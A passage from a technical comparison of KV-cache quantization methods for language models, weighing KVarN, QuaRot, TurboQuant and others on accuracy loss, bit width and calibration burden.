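| KVQuant | 2.4 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 33 |
| TurboQuant in vLLM | 4.6 | 12.2 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5 |

*Points lost by Qwen3-4B compared with a full cache.*

The comparison between KVarN and QuaRot is the most informative about adapting to the data, because both methods use a Hadamard rotation, simple rounding and the same number of bits. KVarN lost less than QuaRot on all five tests. The largest difference was almost 8 points, on MATH500 with the reasoning version of Phi-4. On the same test with Qwen3-4B, the difference was only 0.3 points.

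KVarN matched or beat TurboQuant on every test in the table with half as many bits, but it had an advantage because the 2-bit methods kept some tokens at full precision. They kept up to 256 in most tests and 160 in IFEval. IFEval's answers are at most 1,280 tokens long, so these tokens could make up a large part of the cache.

Using information about the data doesn't guarantee a better result. Kitty and KVQuant both lost more than QuaRot on most of these tests. KVQuant's result is weak evidence against calibration, though, because Muller and colleagues describe the version they tested as ordinary 2-bit rounding with 1 percent of channels at 16 bits, without mentioning the learned codebooks.

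### When a simpler method is good enough

A method that works on any model immediately may be worth a small loss of accuracy. This argument is strongest against methods that need calibration. A few hours of calibration matter little to a company that serves one model to millions of people, but they are a burden for someone who tries a new model every week.

At 4 bits, TurboQuant usually loses so little accuracy that a data-aware method could improve on it only slightly, although FP8 is even simpler when its cache fits in memory. At 3 bits, TurboQuant loses more accuracy on long reasoning tasks than the convenience of ignoring the data justifies.

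The argument is weaker against methods that adapt while the model runs. KIVI, KVarN and SealKV need no calibration either, and Muller and colleagues advertise that their vLLM version of KVarN needs only one flag to switch on. These methods make the cache more complicated, because it holds both compressed blocks and recent tokens waiting to be compressed. They also save less memory on short conversations, where the waiting tokens make up a larger share of the cache.

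TurboQuant already adapts to the data when it treats outlier channels separately. Subtracting a block's average before the rotation would be another small change that wouldn't affect the codebook. The keys of a prompt arrive together during prefill, so only the keys of generated tokens would have to wait for their block to fill.
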